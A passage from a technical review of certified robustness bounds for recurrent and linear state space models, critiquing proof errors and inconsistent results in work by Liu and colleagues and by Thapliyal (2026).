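\kappa\varepsilon\,(1 + \lambda + \lambda^2 + \dots) = \frac{\kappa\varepsilon}{1-\lambda}.
$$

For $\kappa = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit is 0.1 if $\lambda = 0.9$ and 1 if $\lambda = 0.99$. An LSTM that keeps information for a long time has some forget gates close to 1, which forces $\lambda$ close to 1, so the bound is most useful for networks with a short memory.

Liu and colleagues make an error in their proof when they extend the bound to class probabilities. They assume that the softmax over $m$ classes shrinks differences by a factor of at least $\sqrt m$, which for ten classes means to at most 0.32 of their size. But when two classes each have a probability of about one half, slightly raising one score and lowering the other by the same amount changes each of the two probabilities by about half that amount, however many classes there are. Their bound can therefore be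 too small. Applying the bound to the scores before the softmax avoids the problem.

### Linear state space models

Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, studies a similar condition for *state space models*, another family of sequence models. The simplest kind has no gates or curved functions inside the recurrence:

$$
h^{(t)} = A\,h^{(t-1)} + B\,x^{(t)}.
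$$

Let $\lVert A \rVert_\infty$ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of $A$. If this norm is below 1, the half-width of a box around the possible states never exceeds $\varepsilon \lVert B \rVert_\infty / (1 - \lVert A \rVert_\infty)$. A penalty during training can push the norm below 1.

The experiment used a small toxic-comment classifier with eight state variables and inputs of up to 64 words. $\lVert A \rVert_\infty$ was 0.999 with the penalty and 1.091 without it. The penalty raised the certified fraction from 41% to 59% at a radius of 0.0001, and from 0.3% to 26% at 0.001. These radii are smaller than the typical distance between the vectors of a word and the same word with a typing error.

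The evidence about sequence length is less clear. One appendix section reports that the certified fraction without the penalty falls to zero by 32 words, while another reports that it is still 42% at 64 words. The 41% from the main comparison supports the second figure. With the penalty, the fraction falls from almost 100% at four words to 63% at 64 and then levels off. Thapliyal attributes the levelling off to the box reaching its final size. But with $\lVert A \rVert_\infty = 0.999$, the bound has reached only 6% of its limit after 64 steps, so this can't be the explanation.

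Thapliyal also describes the boxes as exact and presents the threshold of 1 as the exact boundary between classifiers that can be certified and those that can't. Neither claim is true in general. One counterexample is the 45-degree rotation that made boxes grow in an earlier example, with the matrix $A$ now also shrinking the two state variables by a factor of 0.8. The row sums of $A$ are then 1.13, so the box still grows at every step. If each variable has its own input, the box's half-width is about $20{,}000\,\varepsilon$ after 64 steps.

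Back-substitution gives the exact answer, because a linear recurrence needs no bounding planes. If the score is $C h^{(T)}$, it can change by at most

$$
\varepsilon \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} \lVert C A^k B \rVert_1.
$$

If the score is the first state variable in the rotation example, this limit stays below $6\,\varepsilon$, whatever the length of the sequence.
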